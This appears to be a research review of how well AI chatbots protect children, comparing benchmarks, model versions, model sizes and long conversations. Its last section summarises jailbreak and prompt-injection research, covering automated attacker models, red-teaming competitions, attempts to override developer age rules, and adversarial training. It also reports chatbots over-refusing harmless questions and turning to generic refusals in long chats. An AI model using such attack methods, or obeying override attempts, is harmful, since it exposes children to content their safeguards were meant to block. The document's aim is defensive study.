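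Or the company may not test the behaviour that got worse. A decline is hard to notice on general safety tests because most leading models already do well on them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists average scores out of 1, ranging from 0.84 for Grok 4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives Gemini 3 Pro a safe rate of 88.06% on standard tests, second only to GPT-5.2. A team at Google that looked only at such results would have had little reason to suspect that the Gemini 3 models did worse with children than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

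An average can hide a decline in one category, even on a child-safety test. If seven of KORA's eight categories rise by 5 points and the eighth falls by 35, the average stays the same. MyDD.ai, a company that had invested heavily in safety before it ran KORA, scored 88.3% overall and more than 95% on sexual content, online safety and bias, but 61.9% on developmental risk. In *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer*, Herlin calls developmental risk the most common blind spot that builders report, because content filters don't catch it and companies' own tests don't cover it.

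Some protections can get worse even after an update meant to protect young people. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that this happened with ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced its teen mode in August 2026. In November, a nonprofit's testers judged 41% of ChatGPT's answers to simulated children harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). That figure can't be compared with KORA's because the testers chose their own questions and standards.

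### Testing every new version

If safety doesn't reliably carry over from one model to the next, a company has to test again at each release. It also has to test each variant, since GPT-5.2 and its conversational version scored 12 points apart. One KORA conversation takes seven calls to language models: two for the child's later messages, three for the tested model's replies and two for the judge. Running all 6,000 scenarios therefore takes 42,000 calls, or 84,000 if the company tests with and without stating the child's age.

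This is manageable for a large company, and Herlin says connecting an app to KORA should take less than an hour. Most of the work comes after a bad result. The company Pebble switched to another model provider partly because of its KORA scores, then revised its instructions and ran the test again. An app maker that finds a new model worse can do the same, or stay with the old model for as long as its supplier offers it. The work grows with the number of releases, so a company that updates its model every two months has more to do than one that updates yearly, even if both companies' models become equally capable over that time.

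Automated tests of this kind leave out many of a product's other safeguards. Human testers can check all the safeguards together, but this is slow. At the Youth AI Safety Institute, staff set up accounts for a specific age, hold the conversations themselves and review the answers. Torney says in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that a full assessment can take weeks, by which time the product may have changed. The scoring guide also needs updating as companies add features and teenagers invent slang.

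Independent testing is also only starting to cover children. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, announced in August 2026 that it was developing tests focused on young people (Mock and Parham, 2026, *Child AI Safety*). In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Measuring that balance would be useful in a child-safety test, but the index covers safety in general.

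Scores from successive models are also harder to compare when the test itself changes. KORA has expanded its list to 26 risks, and its software now also grades seven patterns of behaviour, such as flattery and manipulative attempts to keep a child talking. If the judge changes as well, a new model may score lower only because the grading became stricter. KORA's software can reduce this problem by having a new judge grade stored conversations from older models, so that researchers can compare old and new models by the same standard.

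### Newer, more capable or differently graded

KORA's results show that newer models are not always safer for children. This doesn't mean that more capable models are less safe, because newer models aren't always more capable. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, scored below GPT-5.2, but it is made for quick replies and may be weaker at difficult reasoning. GPT-5.4 also scored below GPT-5.2, and it is a better test of the pessimistic argument because OpenAI released it as a leading model.

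A general capability index allows a rough check on later models. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 60 on an index combining ten tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 57. GPT-5.5 failed less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro in CAREBench, so the more capable of these two models was also safer. But Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7, failed less than a quarter as often as Gemini. Opus 4.7 only tied with Gemini on the index, so unless Opus 4.6 was more capable than its successor, greater capability can't explain the difference. Three models are too few to establish a trend. A better study would compare capability and child-safety scores for all 32 of KORA's models, looking at each company separately.

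The two child-safety tests also gave different results for GPT-5.4, which placed near the top for online safety in KORA but last in CAREBench. The user in KORA is always a child, whereas most of CAREBench's categories cover bad actors, and a model can respond carefully to a child yet still help an adult who is targeting one. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that many of GPT-5.4's failures were in the bad-actor categories, including online grooming, surveillance and impersonation. GPT-5.5 improved overall, but it still failed 47% of the prompts on online grooming and exploitation, and 56% of those in which a user treats the AI as a person.

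The choice of judge can also affect scores. KORA's default judge is GPT-5.2, which is also OpenAI's highest-scoring model. If GPT-5.2 grades its own answers generously, both the rise from GPT-4o and the later fall look larger than they were. That bias can't easily explain the declines at Google and xAI, whose models were all graded by another company's model, or Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. apgard, which built its mental health test on KORA's software, avoided the problem by never letting a model grade itself. Using several judges also reduces the influence of any one of them. Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* compared five independent judges on prompts in 23 languages and found agreement of up to κ = 0.71.

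KORA's score is also based on very short conversations, with only three messages from the child. The score could rise after an update that improves a model's first replies, even if the model is just as likely to give in later in the conversation. KORA's software can now continue a stored conversation to eight turns with the same model, child and judge, which would show whether a gain between releases lasts beyond the opening exchange.

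## Model size, age cues and long conversations

KIDBench uses longer conversations than KORA and makes it easier to isolate the effect of capability. Arif and colleagues tested models of several sizes from the same families, varied how much the models could infer about the user, and had a simulated child keep asking for five turns. Their results, published in May 2026, are the best evidence that more capable models can be safer for children, but that advantage mostly disappears when nothing indicates that the user is a child.

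### One question asked three ways

KIDBench's 500 single questions for ages 7 to 11 fall into ten categories of 50. Nine cover risks such as self-harm, bullying and online privacy. The tenth contains harmless questions, such as why the sky is blue, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

In the plain version of one question, the user asks whether it is safe to share a real name online. In the version that implies a child, the user is playing a game, and a new friend wants their real name to find them on another app. The third condition repeats the plain question but gives the age range in the hidden instructions. The scores below average the judge's marks for five of its six qualities, leaving out cultural fit, which the researchers tested separately. A number followed by B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, or adjustable values.

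| Model | No sign of a child | Child implied | Age stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.79 | 3.03 | 3.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.81 | 3.11 | 4.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.74 | 3.52 | 4.40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.88 | 3.98 | 4.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.82 | 4.14 | 4.85 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 2.94 | 3.90 | 4.61 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.93 | 3.59 | 4.68 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 3.14 | 4.29 | 4.98 |
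| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.31 | 4.43 | 4.87 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 2.92 | 4.27 | 4.87 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 3.06 | 3.99 | 4.87 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 3.03 | 4.00 | 4.76 |

Compared with no sign of a child, an implied child raised scores by 0.887 points on average and a stated age by 1.667.

Model size made little difference in the first condition. Gemma-4-31B scored 2.82, barely above the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and slightly below the 12-billion one. The judge rated 88.0% of the answers in this condition as unsuited to a child's level of development and 79.6% as lacking adequate protective advice. These figures partly reflect the method, since it is reasonable for a model with no information about the user to answer as it would answer an adult. But real children often ask questions that don't reveal their age, and a better model doesn't help them much unless something else in the product supplies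 it.

### How well models used hints

The second condition tests the optimistic argument's first premise, that a more capable model infers more from the same words. One way to compare models is to ask how much of the benefit of knowing the age they obtained from hints alone:

share = (score with child implied − score with no sign) / (score with age stated − score with no sign).

For Llama-3.2-3B this is 0.24/1.08, or 22%. The share rises to 25% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 43% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Among the Gemma models it rises with size, from 47% to 56% to 65%. Larger models in both families therefore made better use of the same hints, as the optimistic argument predicts.

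Size explains only part of the difference. Qwen-3.5-4B reached 57%, while the older Qwen-3-8B, which is twice as large, reached only 38%. Gemma-4-31B is also from a newer generation than the two smaller Gemma models, so some of its advantage may come from better training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest share, 72%, but the judge was the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which may have favoured a familiar style. The versions that imply a child also describe the situation in more detail, so a model might give a better answer because of the added detail about the new friend in the game, without having inferred anything about age.

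With hints, answers that encouraged or enabled something harmful fell only from 13.5% to 10.2%. Factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%, possibly because simplifying an explanation makes it easier to get wrong.

Stating the age helped every model, as it did in KORA. The smallest Llama scored 3.87 when told the age, higher than any model in the table scored without any sign that the user was a child. A company would have gained more from adding one sentence about the age to the instructions than from choosing a larger model.

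Advice that usually helps children can be wrong for a particular child. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm. Only 30.8% clearly named an adult outside the situation, and about a quarter recommended talking to a parent or family member without excluding the person who might be responsible. The Llama models made this mistake especially often. A filter that looks for the words "trusted adult" would pass many of these answers.

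Stronger models had a much clearer advantage in languages other than English. The researchers translated the plain questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. In Urdu, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 2.79 to 1.27, close to the lowest possible score, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 3.14 to 2.63, while Gemma-4-31B rose from 2.82 to 3.34. A small model that seems adequate in an English test may therefore be nearly useless to a child who writes in Urdu. Here greater general ability probably protects children directly, because a model has to write a language well before it can give suitable answers in it.

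### Five questions in a row

In KIDBench's 100 longer conversations, Gemma-4-31B played the child for five turns. Three people checked 100 of its questions and rated 70% clearly childlike, 26% childlike with minor problems and 4% not childlike.

The researchers measured decline in two ways. They fitted a straight line to the scores over the five turns to find how many points the model lost per turn. They also calculated the peak drop, which is the first answer's score minus the lowest score among the other four.

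Suppose a model's five answers score 4.6, 4.4, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.0. The fitted line falls by 0.14 points per turn, and the peak drop is 4.6 − 3.6 = 1.0. If the third answer had scored 4.3 instead, the peak drop would be 0.6, but the slope would be the same, because the middle of five evenly spaced points doesn't affect it. The slope can therefore fail to reflect a single bad answer, which might be the one a frightened child acts on. The peak drop reflects that answer but doesn't show whether the model recovered afterwards.

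Most stronger models' scores fell more slowly over long conversations. When the user's age was stated, the three Gemma models lost 0.168, 0.048 and 0.011 points per turn, from smallest to largest. Qwen-3-8B lost 0.160 and Qwen-3.6-27B lost 0.030. GPT-5-Mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite each lost less than 0.04.

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the table with a stated size, is the important exception. It lost 0.206 points per turn, more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama (0.130) and almost as much as the smallest one (0.222). It did worst on self-harm, losing 0.516 points per turn, or about two points between the first and fifth answers. That figure is imprecise because each category has only ten scenarios, but a product built on this model could give an upset child a kind first answer and little more than a refusal by the fifth.

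According to Arif and colleagues, the decline came mainly from more generic refusals and less emotional support, particularly in the Llama models, rather than from a general increase in harmful content. For example, with the age stated, Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.289 points per turn on emotional support but only 0.064 on content safety. A test that counted refusals as successes would have missed most of the decline.

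The other model families fit this pattern less well. When the researchers did not state the age, content safety fell faster than any of the other four qualities in eight of the nine remaining models with published slopes. Several of these declines were tiny, and the judge's content-safety score also covers false statements, so the declines don't necessarily mean that the models gave dangerous advice. Still, a long conversation can reduce a model's content safety as well as its warmth.

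Stating the age raised scores throughout the conversation but did not slow the decline. The difference in slope between the two conditions could be due to chance (p = 0.127), and the peak drops were almost the same.

Even models that were otherwise steady declined on sexual content. With the age stated, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 0.264 points per turn and Qwen-3.6-27B lost 0.238, or roughly a point each over the conversation. In these scenarios, an innocent child keeps asking for a fuller explanation. Each request is only slightly more specific than the last, so it may be hard for a model to tell where to stop.

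### A small model trained for children

Llama-3.3-70B's results suggest that size alone is not enough. Arif and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model specifically to answer children, to test whether a large model is necessary.

The researchers first collected answers from six other models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3.6-27B. Each answer went through two rounds of criticism by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and revision. The researchers kept the 22,097 answers that earned full marks for all five qualities and trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate them. In a second stage, the new model wrote its own answers and received rewards for good ones. The rewards came from KIDGuardLlama, a separate small model trained to predict DeepSeek's marks. It predicted the exact mark 80% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time.

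The resulting model, KIDLlama, scored 4.92 on questions with no sign of a child, compared with 2.81 for the Llama model it started from. When the child's age was stated, KIDLlama's score fell by 0.022 points per turn over five turns, compared with 0.130 for the original model. Even a small toy company could afford the computing for the training and testing, which the researchers estimate at 30 to 40 hours on a high-end AI chip in a cloud service, not counting their use of other companies' models.

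These scores should be treated with caution because DeepSeek-V4-Pro selected the training examples, taught the guard model that gave the rewards, and graded the final model. KIDLlama may have learned to give answers that DeepSeek scores highly as well as answers that suit children. In a more independent check, three people, one of them a parent and another expecting a child, compared its answers with those of Qwen-3.6-27B on 90 questions. All three preferred KIDLlama more often, in 53, 56 and 53 cases against 27, 34 and 37 for Qwen, with ten ties in total, although they agreed with one another only moderately (κ = 0.452). A child psychologist and a reviewer trained in psychology also preferred KIDLlama in blind comparisons, but their feedback included advice to validate children's feelings less readily.

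KIDLlama, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose, gave children better answers than a general model more than three times its size. This supports the view that companies' training choices matter more than capability. But capability still contributed, because larger models, including Qwen-3.6-27B, generated most of KIDLlama's training data. Better general models could therefore provide better training data for future small models.

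KIDLlama scores highly even without any sign that the user is a child, because it answers everyone as if they were one. That suits a talking toy or a homework app for eight-year-olds, but ChatGPT would annoy most of its users if it did the same. A general chatbot therefore still has to recognise which of its users are children.

### Chinese teenagers and larger models

KIDBench stops at age 11 and uses questions written in English. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, tested 13 open-weight models in Chinese on situations involving teenagers, such as spending family money on gifts for a livestreamer. Their benchmark, QH-Bench, has 715 single questions and 100 four-turn conversations. An AI judge scores the models' answers from −2, for an answer that clearly contributes to the risk, to +2, for one that is both safe and useful.

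| Model family | Size (billions) | Single questions | Four-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | −0.54 | −1.53 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.23 | −0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| InternLM2.5 | 1.8 | −0.26 | −1.28 |
| InternLM2.5 | 7 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2.5 | 20 | 1.14 | 0.65 |
| GLM-4 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| GLM-4 | 32 | 0.46 | 1.31 |
| GLM-Z1 | 9 | −0.43 | −0.88 |
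| GLM-Z1 | 32 | −0.11 | −0.84 |

Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones of the same family, and the advantage was greater in conversations than on single questions. Between the smallest and largest InternLM models, scores rose by 1.40 points on single questions and 1.93 in conversations. This comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of questions differ, but the larger gain in conversations makes sense because the last message was written to be dangerous only in light of the earlier ones, and a small model may lose track of those.

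The benefit of size seems to level off. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than the 14-billion version. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models on 1,283 prompts for children and teenagers and found a similar ceiling in older models. Llama 2 scored 4.61 out of 5 with 7 billion parameters and 4.58 with 70 billion. Only the very smallest models did much worse.

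The GLM-Z1 models, which are trained to reason before answering, did far worse than GLM-4 models of the same size. MinorBench found a similar gap between Llama 3.3 70B and its reasoning version. However, QH-Bench limited every answer to 512 tokens (short pieces of text), and a reasoning model may have used up much of that limit before it reached its advice. The QH-Bench result is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning itself makes a model less safe.

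Each of the 13 models gave answers that made the risk worse on nine to fourteen of 15 questions about meeting strangers or online contacts in person. Models did worst overall in conversations where the user builds a relationship with the chatbot and then appeals to loyalty or secrecy, and 70% of these received negative scores. GLM-4-32B, the best model in conversations, failed six of ten. The judge was probably too strict, since it gave the lower score in 38 of its 40 disagreements with a human rater. The failure rates are therefore less reliable than the ranking of the models.

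### When a teenager refuses help

Four or five turns is still a short conversation for a teenager talking about a bad week. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current chatbots in conversations of up to 20 exchanges, based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. When a chatbot offered help or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. For example, the simulated teenager might agree to talk to a parent in one copy and refuse in the other. Because the copies were identical up to that point, any later difference came from the teenager's reply or from chance.

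Without special instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria, counting a failure in any version of a scenario. With instructions that stated the user's age and set rules for talking to teenagers, they failed 24.9%. Although all the models were recent, their failure rates without the instructions varied widely, from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

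When users refused outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without SAFE-Teen's instructions, but by only 1.6 points with them. In KIDBench, stating the user's age did not slow the decline. The most likely reason for SAFE-Teen's better result is the rules in its instructions, which told the model to discourage dependence in addition to giving the user's age.

The instructions worked less well on other problems. When a teenager pushed back against a limit, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 9.9 points with the instructions and 11.8 without them. The chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases, with or without the instructions.

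Mock and colleagues also read the reasoning that nine of the models produced before answering. When the reasoning didn't mention a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but didn't include every step the situation called for, 58% failed. When it mentioned the risk and included every step, 14% failed. The cases in that last group may have been easier, and the saved reasoning may omit some of what influenced the reply. But the figures suggest that a model that is better at noticing risks is not much safer unless it is also trained in how to respond to them.

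### What developers say about long chats

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide for companies and mental health organisations, reports that Anthropic has also described difficulty keeping a model safe throughout a conversation.

OpenAI has since said that GPT-5 gives over 25% fewer problematic responses in mental health emergencies than its predecessor (Waters, 2025, *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features*). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) then reported that an update to the default model had reduced unsatisfactory answers by a further 65% to 80%. heise online's *ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's figure for reliability in longer conversations as 95%, which would still leave one in twenty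 going wrong if it means 95% of conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in long conversations that become riskier over time. In conversations about suicide or self-harm, the number of safe responses rose by half, and in those about harming other people it rose by 16%. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and none is specifically about children.

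The October and May gains came from work aimed specifically at this problem, with help from mental health experts. They show that a company can make long conversations safer without waiting for a more capable model, but also that the problem persisted through GPT-5 and needed separate work afterwards.

### Whether longer use cancels the gain

A steadier model may not protect a child better if the child talks to it for much longer. The KIDBench figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer that would have to be. With the age stated, Qwen-3.6-27B scored 4.98 on single questions and lost 0.030 points per turn in conversation, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.87 on single questions. If Qwen's decline continued in a straight line, it would fall to the small model's starting level after

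(4.98 − 3.87) / 0.030 = 37 further replies.

By then the small model would be far worse, so the stronger model keeps its advantage in conversations of equal length. It loses that advantage only if it also keeps the child talking for dozens more replies. A lonely teenager could exchange that many messages in an evening, but a nine-year-old asking about volcanoes probably would not.

The straight-line projection is a guess, since KIDBench stops at five turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models with persistent adversarial users, not children. The models' rates of safe replies fell from 85% to 100% at the first reply to 38% to 61% by the sixth and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first. Most of the loss came early, which suggests that extending a five-turn slope exaggerates the later decline, but the models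 never recovered. Some AI toys' filters have also weakened within a single chat, and testers have held hour-long conversations with ChatGPT to look for the same problem.

Memory complicates the estimate because the model can carry information from earlier chats into a new one. *AI and Suicide Prevention* warns that memory can deepen a user's dependence and carry harmful beliefs from one conversation to the next. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) tested AI agents that act on a user's behalf and found that even ordinary preferences saved to memory could make an agent less cautious later. But Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial found that access to earlier chats had little effect on adults' attachment.

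Memory can also protect users. If the fourteen-year-old footballer mentioned on Monday that she had stopped eating lunch, a chatbot that remembers this is more likely to recognise what she means when she asks for a lighter meal plan on Thursday. OpenAI's "safety summaries" are short notes about earlier warning signs of suicide, self-harm or violence, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the May update improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes don't yet cover eating disorders or emotional dependence, although both can develop over many chats.

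The evidence therefore does not show that longer use cancels the gain in steadiness. That would happen most easily with teenagers who use a chatbot as a companion, because their conversations can be long and each one may build on the last. A company can reduce that risk by limiting session length, which works equally well with weak and strong models. But a strict limit could cut a child off just as they begin to describe an emergency, so the product would need an exception for children in danger, and the model would have to recognise when it applied.

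## Deliberate circumvention as models and attackers improve

Some users deliberately try to get past safeguards, unlike the simulated children in most of these tests. More capable AI could make this harder or easier, because the models that attackers can use improve along with the models they attack. In experiments that measured the capability of both, jailbreaks succeeded more often the more capable the attacker was relative to the target. But a company's training choices can outweigh this effect.

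### Models attacking models

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another, which let them score attackers and targets on the same scale. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on subjects from physics to law, scored from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open-weight models whose refusal training had been removed so that their reluctance would not distort the results. The 29 targets kept their safety training and included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts to get an answer to each of 50 harmful requests from a standard collection, and one success per request was enough. The researchers used up to four automated methods that imitate human persuasion and kept the result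 of the most successful method for each pair. The figures therefore apply to a persistent attacker, and a user who tries once or twice would succeed less often.

An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. More capable targets resisted better. Success fell gradually as target scores approached that of the strongest attacker, about 0.62, and quickly once they passed it. When the researchers repeated one of the methods with a different set of requests, the same pattern appeared, but every attacker succeeded more often, so the exact percentages depend on what the attacker asks for.

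Scores in the social sciences and related subjects, such as psychology, health and philosophy, predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers rely on psychological insight, though the correlation doesn't prove it. If they are right, a company that removed this skill from its chatbot might also make the chatbot worse at recognizing when a child is frightened.

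### The capability gap

The researchers summarised their results in a formula. It uses the logit of a score,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the logit, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50. This reflects the idea that the last few points on a test are the hardest to gain. The capability gap is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

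and for the typical target in the study,

logit(attack success rate) ≈ 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

Panfilov and colleagues applied this formula to a hypothetical human attacker with a score of 0.898. Against a target that scores 0.80, the gap is 2.175 − 1.386 = 0.789. The right-hand side of the formula is then 1.73 × 0.789 − 0.79 = 0.575, which gives a predicted success rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.575)), meaning the attacker gets about 64% of harmful requests answered. The other success rates below are calculated the same way.

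| Attacker's score | Target at 0.80 | Target at 0.898 | Target at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 9% | 2% | under 1% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.898 | 64% | 31% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 87% | 63% | 31% |

An attack's predicted success falls if only the target model improves (rows) and rises if only the attacker improves (columns). The prediction is always 31% when their scores are equal, so greater capability brings no gain in protection if both improve at the same pace.

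Most of this table is extrapolation, because no attacker in the experiment scored above 0.62. No person took part, so the score of 0.898 for human ability is an assumption. People also reuse successful tricks across requests, which the automated methods did not do. A model trained specifically to attack may be far more dangerous than other models with the same general score.

### Models that do not fit the curve

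Four early Llama models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues offer two explanations. Llama 2 refused too much in general, including some harmless questions. The Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training, which uses examples of attacks to teach a model to resist them. Later Llama models returned to the usual trend.

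A company can therefore make a model safer than its capability would suggest, and then lose that advantage in a later release. The measures that make the model safer can also block harmless requests.

Differences between companies can be larger still. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models try to get nine target models to comply with 70 harmful requests, some about self-harm and suicide, over ten-turn conversations. Claude 4 Sonnet gave an answer with the highest harm rating to 2.86% of the requests, and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. The rate for Llama 3.1 70B was 32.86%, less than half that of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash (71.43%).

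The attackers' success rates varied almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 obtained the most harmful kind of answer for 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so for only 12.86%. Qwen often revealed its plan to the target, and it sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A generally capable model can therefore be a poor attacker if it won't or can't stick to the task.

Public competitions show an even weaker link between capability and resistance. Participants mostly tried to make AI agents break their rules, often by planting instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent would read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models by almost 2,000 participants. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. In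 one scenario, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14 and could not legally buy a gun. Participants got even one of the most resistant models to break that rule.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report similar results from a later competition with 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model. Overall, capability correlated weakly with resistance. The UK AI Security Institute has also found little correlation between the two.

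These results conflict less with the capability gap than they seem to. Panfilov and colleagues compared models ranging from half a billion parameters to the leading models of early 2025, so the differences in capability were very large. The competitions used different kinds of attack and compared mostly leading models. Those models are much closer in ability, and the companies' safety training probably explains more of the variation among them. A parent choosing between two current chatbots would therefore learn little about how well each resists attack from knowing which is more capable.

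### Size, training and the cost of attack

Filters raise the same question as chatbots, since many are models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) mainly studied models of this kind, from two families that together ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They used automated attacks that add text to a message to make the model misclassify it.

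Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same family was easier to fool than one about 50 times smaller. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that grade text. Of three sizes, the middle one was generally the hardest to attack, and one kind of attack worked better as size increased. A company that replaces its filter with a larger one can't assume the new one is harder to trick.

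Adversarial training helped much more reliably. In several of Howe and colleagues' tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but more computing power. They also resisted slightly altered attacks better, although no model reliably resisted attacks that had changed more.

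The researchers then asked how much each side has to spend. Suppose that D is the computing power used for adversarial training and A is the computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their results for a given model roughly follow

A = c × D^s,

where c and s are constants. If s were 1, doubling the defence would double the cost of attack. In the experiments s was always below 1. If it were 0.5, for example, a company would have to quadruple its spending just to double the attacker's. With a model of fixed size, the attacker therefore gains ground when both sides increase their spending equally.

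Larger models helped the defender, because attacking them took more computing power for the same amount used in defence. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large and well-trained model would eventually take more computing power than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this only as a possibility. They mostly tested filters and other classifiers rather than chatbots, and real products combine several defences.

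Developers can train a model to resist attackers better without replacing it with a more capable one. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Uribe and colleagues (2026) paid 127 people to make GPT-5-Mini break rules in its instructions. The attackers succeeded on 36% of the tasks with the original model and 12% after it was trained to put a developer's rules above a user's. Adding a filter on its answers reduced this to 7%. The attackers also made more attempts per task against the trained model, an average of 52, up from 33 against the original.

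This matters for children because companies often put their rules for young users in such instructions. A teenager who tells a chatbot to ignore its age settings is asking it to put a user's wishes above the developer's. The experiment's participants were adults attacking artificial rules, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often teenagers would succeed.

OpenAI has since applied similar training on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders learned to resist one approach, the attacker had to find another. The work used roughly as much computing power as the final reinforcement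 learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human participants had in scenarios from a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a later test of planted instructions, GPT-Red succeeded against that model less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of attempts in one class of attack in which a user tries to override the developer's rules, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. When tested on kinds of scenario and attack kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 still resisted between about half and 89% of attempts.

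GPT-5.6 is also more capable than GPT-5.1, so these figures can't show how much of the gain came from the new training. The IH-Challenge results suggest that the training contributed a good deal, because the underlying model stayed the same there. However, GPT-Red has been trained less on attacks that take several turns and on attempts to obtain prohibited content. A teenager who spends an evening pressing a chatbot to discuss self-harm after it refuses would be doing both. OpenAI plans to extend the training to these cases.

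The project also affects the cost of maintaining safeguards. If models become too hard for human testers to break, companies will need capable attacking models to find the remaining weaknesses. OpenAI can afford to build one. A small company that makes a companion app probably can't, but it benefits if it buys access to a model that has already had this training. It would still have to test the instructions and filters it added.

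### Giving the model more time to think

A developer can let a reasoning model write out more of its reasoning before it answers, without retraining it. The developer can then test whether the extra reasoning by itself protects the model.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that models often resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that had no special training against the attacks. When the correct behaviour was clear, as in a maths problem with one right answer, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero with more reasoning. Extra reasoning helped less consistently with harmful requests, because attackers could find wordings for which an answer did not clearly break the rules.

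Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law to an unusual case, but it doesn't make a vague law clearer. Many rules that protect children are vague. "Never give a user under 18 a daily calorie limit" is fairly clear, so a model with more time might notice that the footballer's request for a "lighter match-day plan" amounts to asking for one. "Do not encourage dependence" is harder to apply, because a kind reply to a lonely child may both help the child and encourage dependence.

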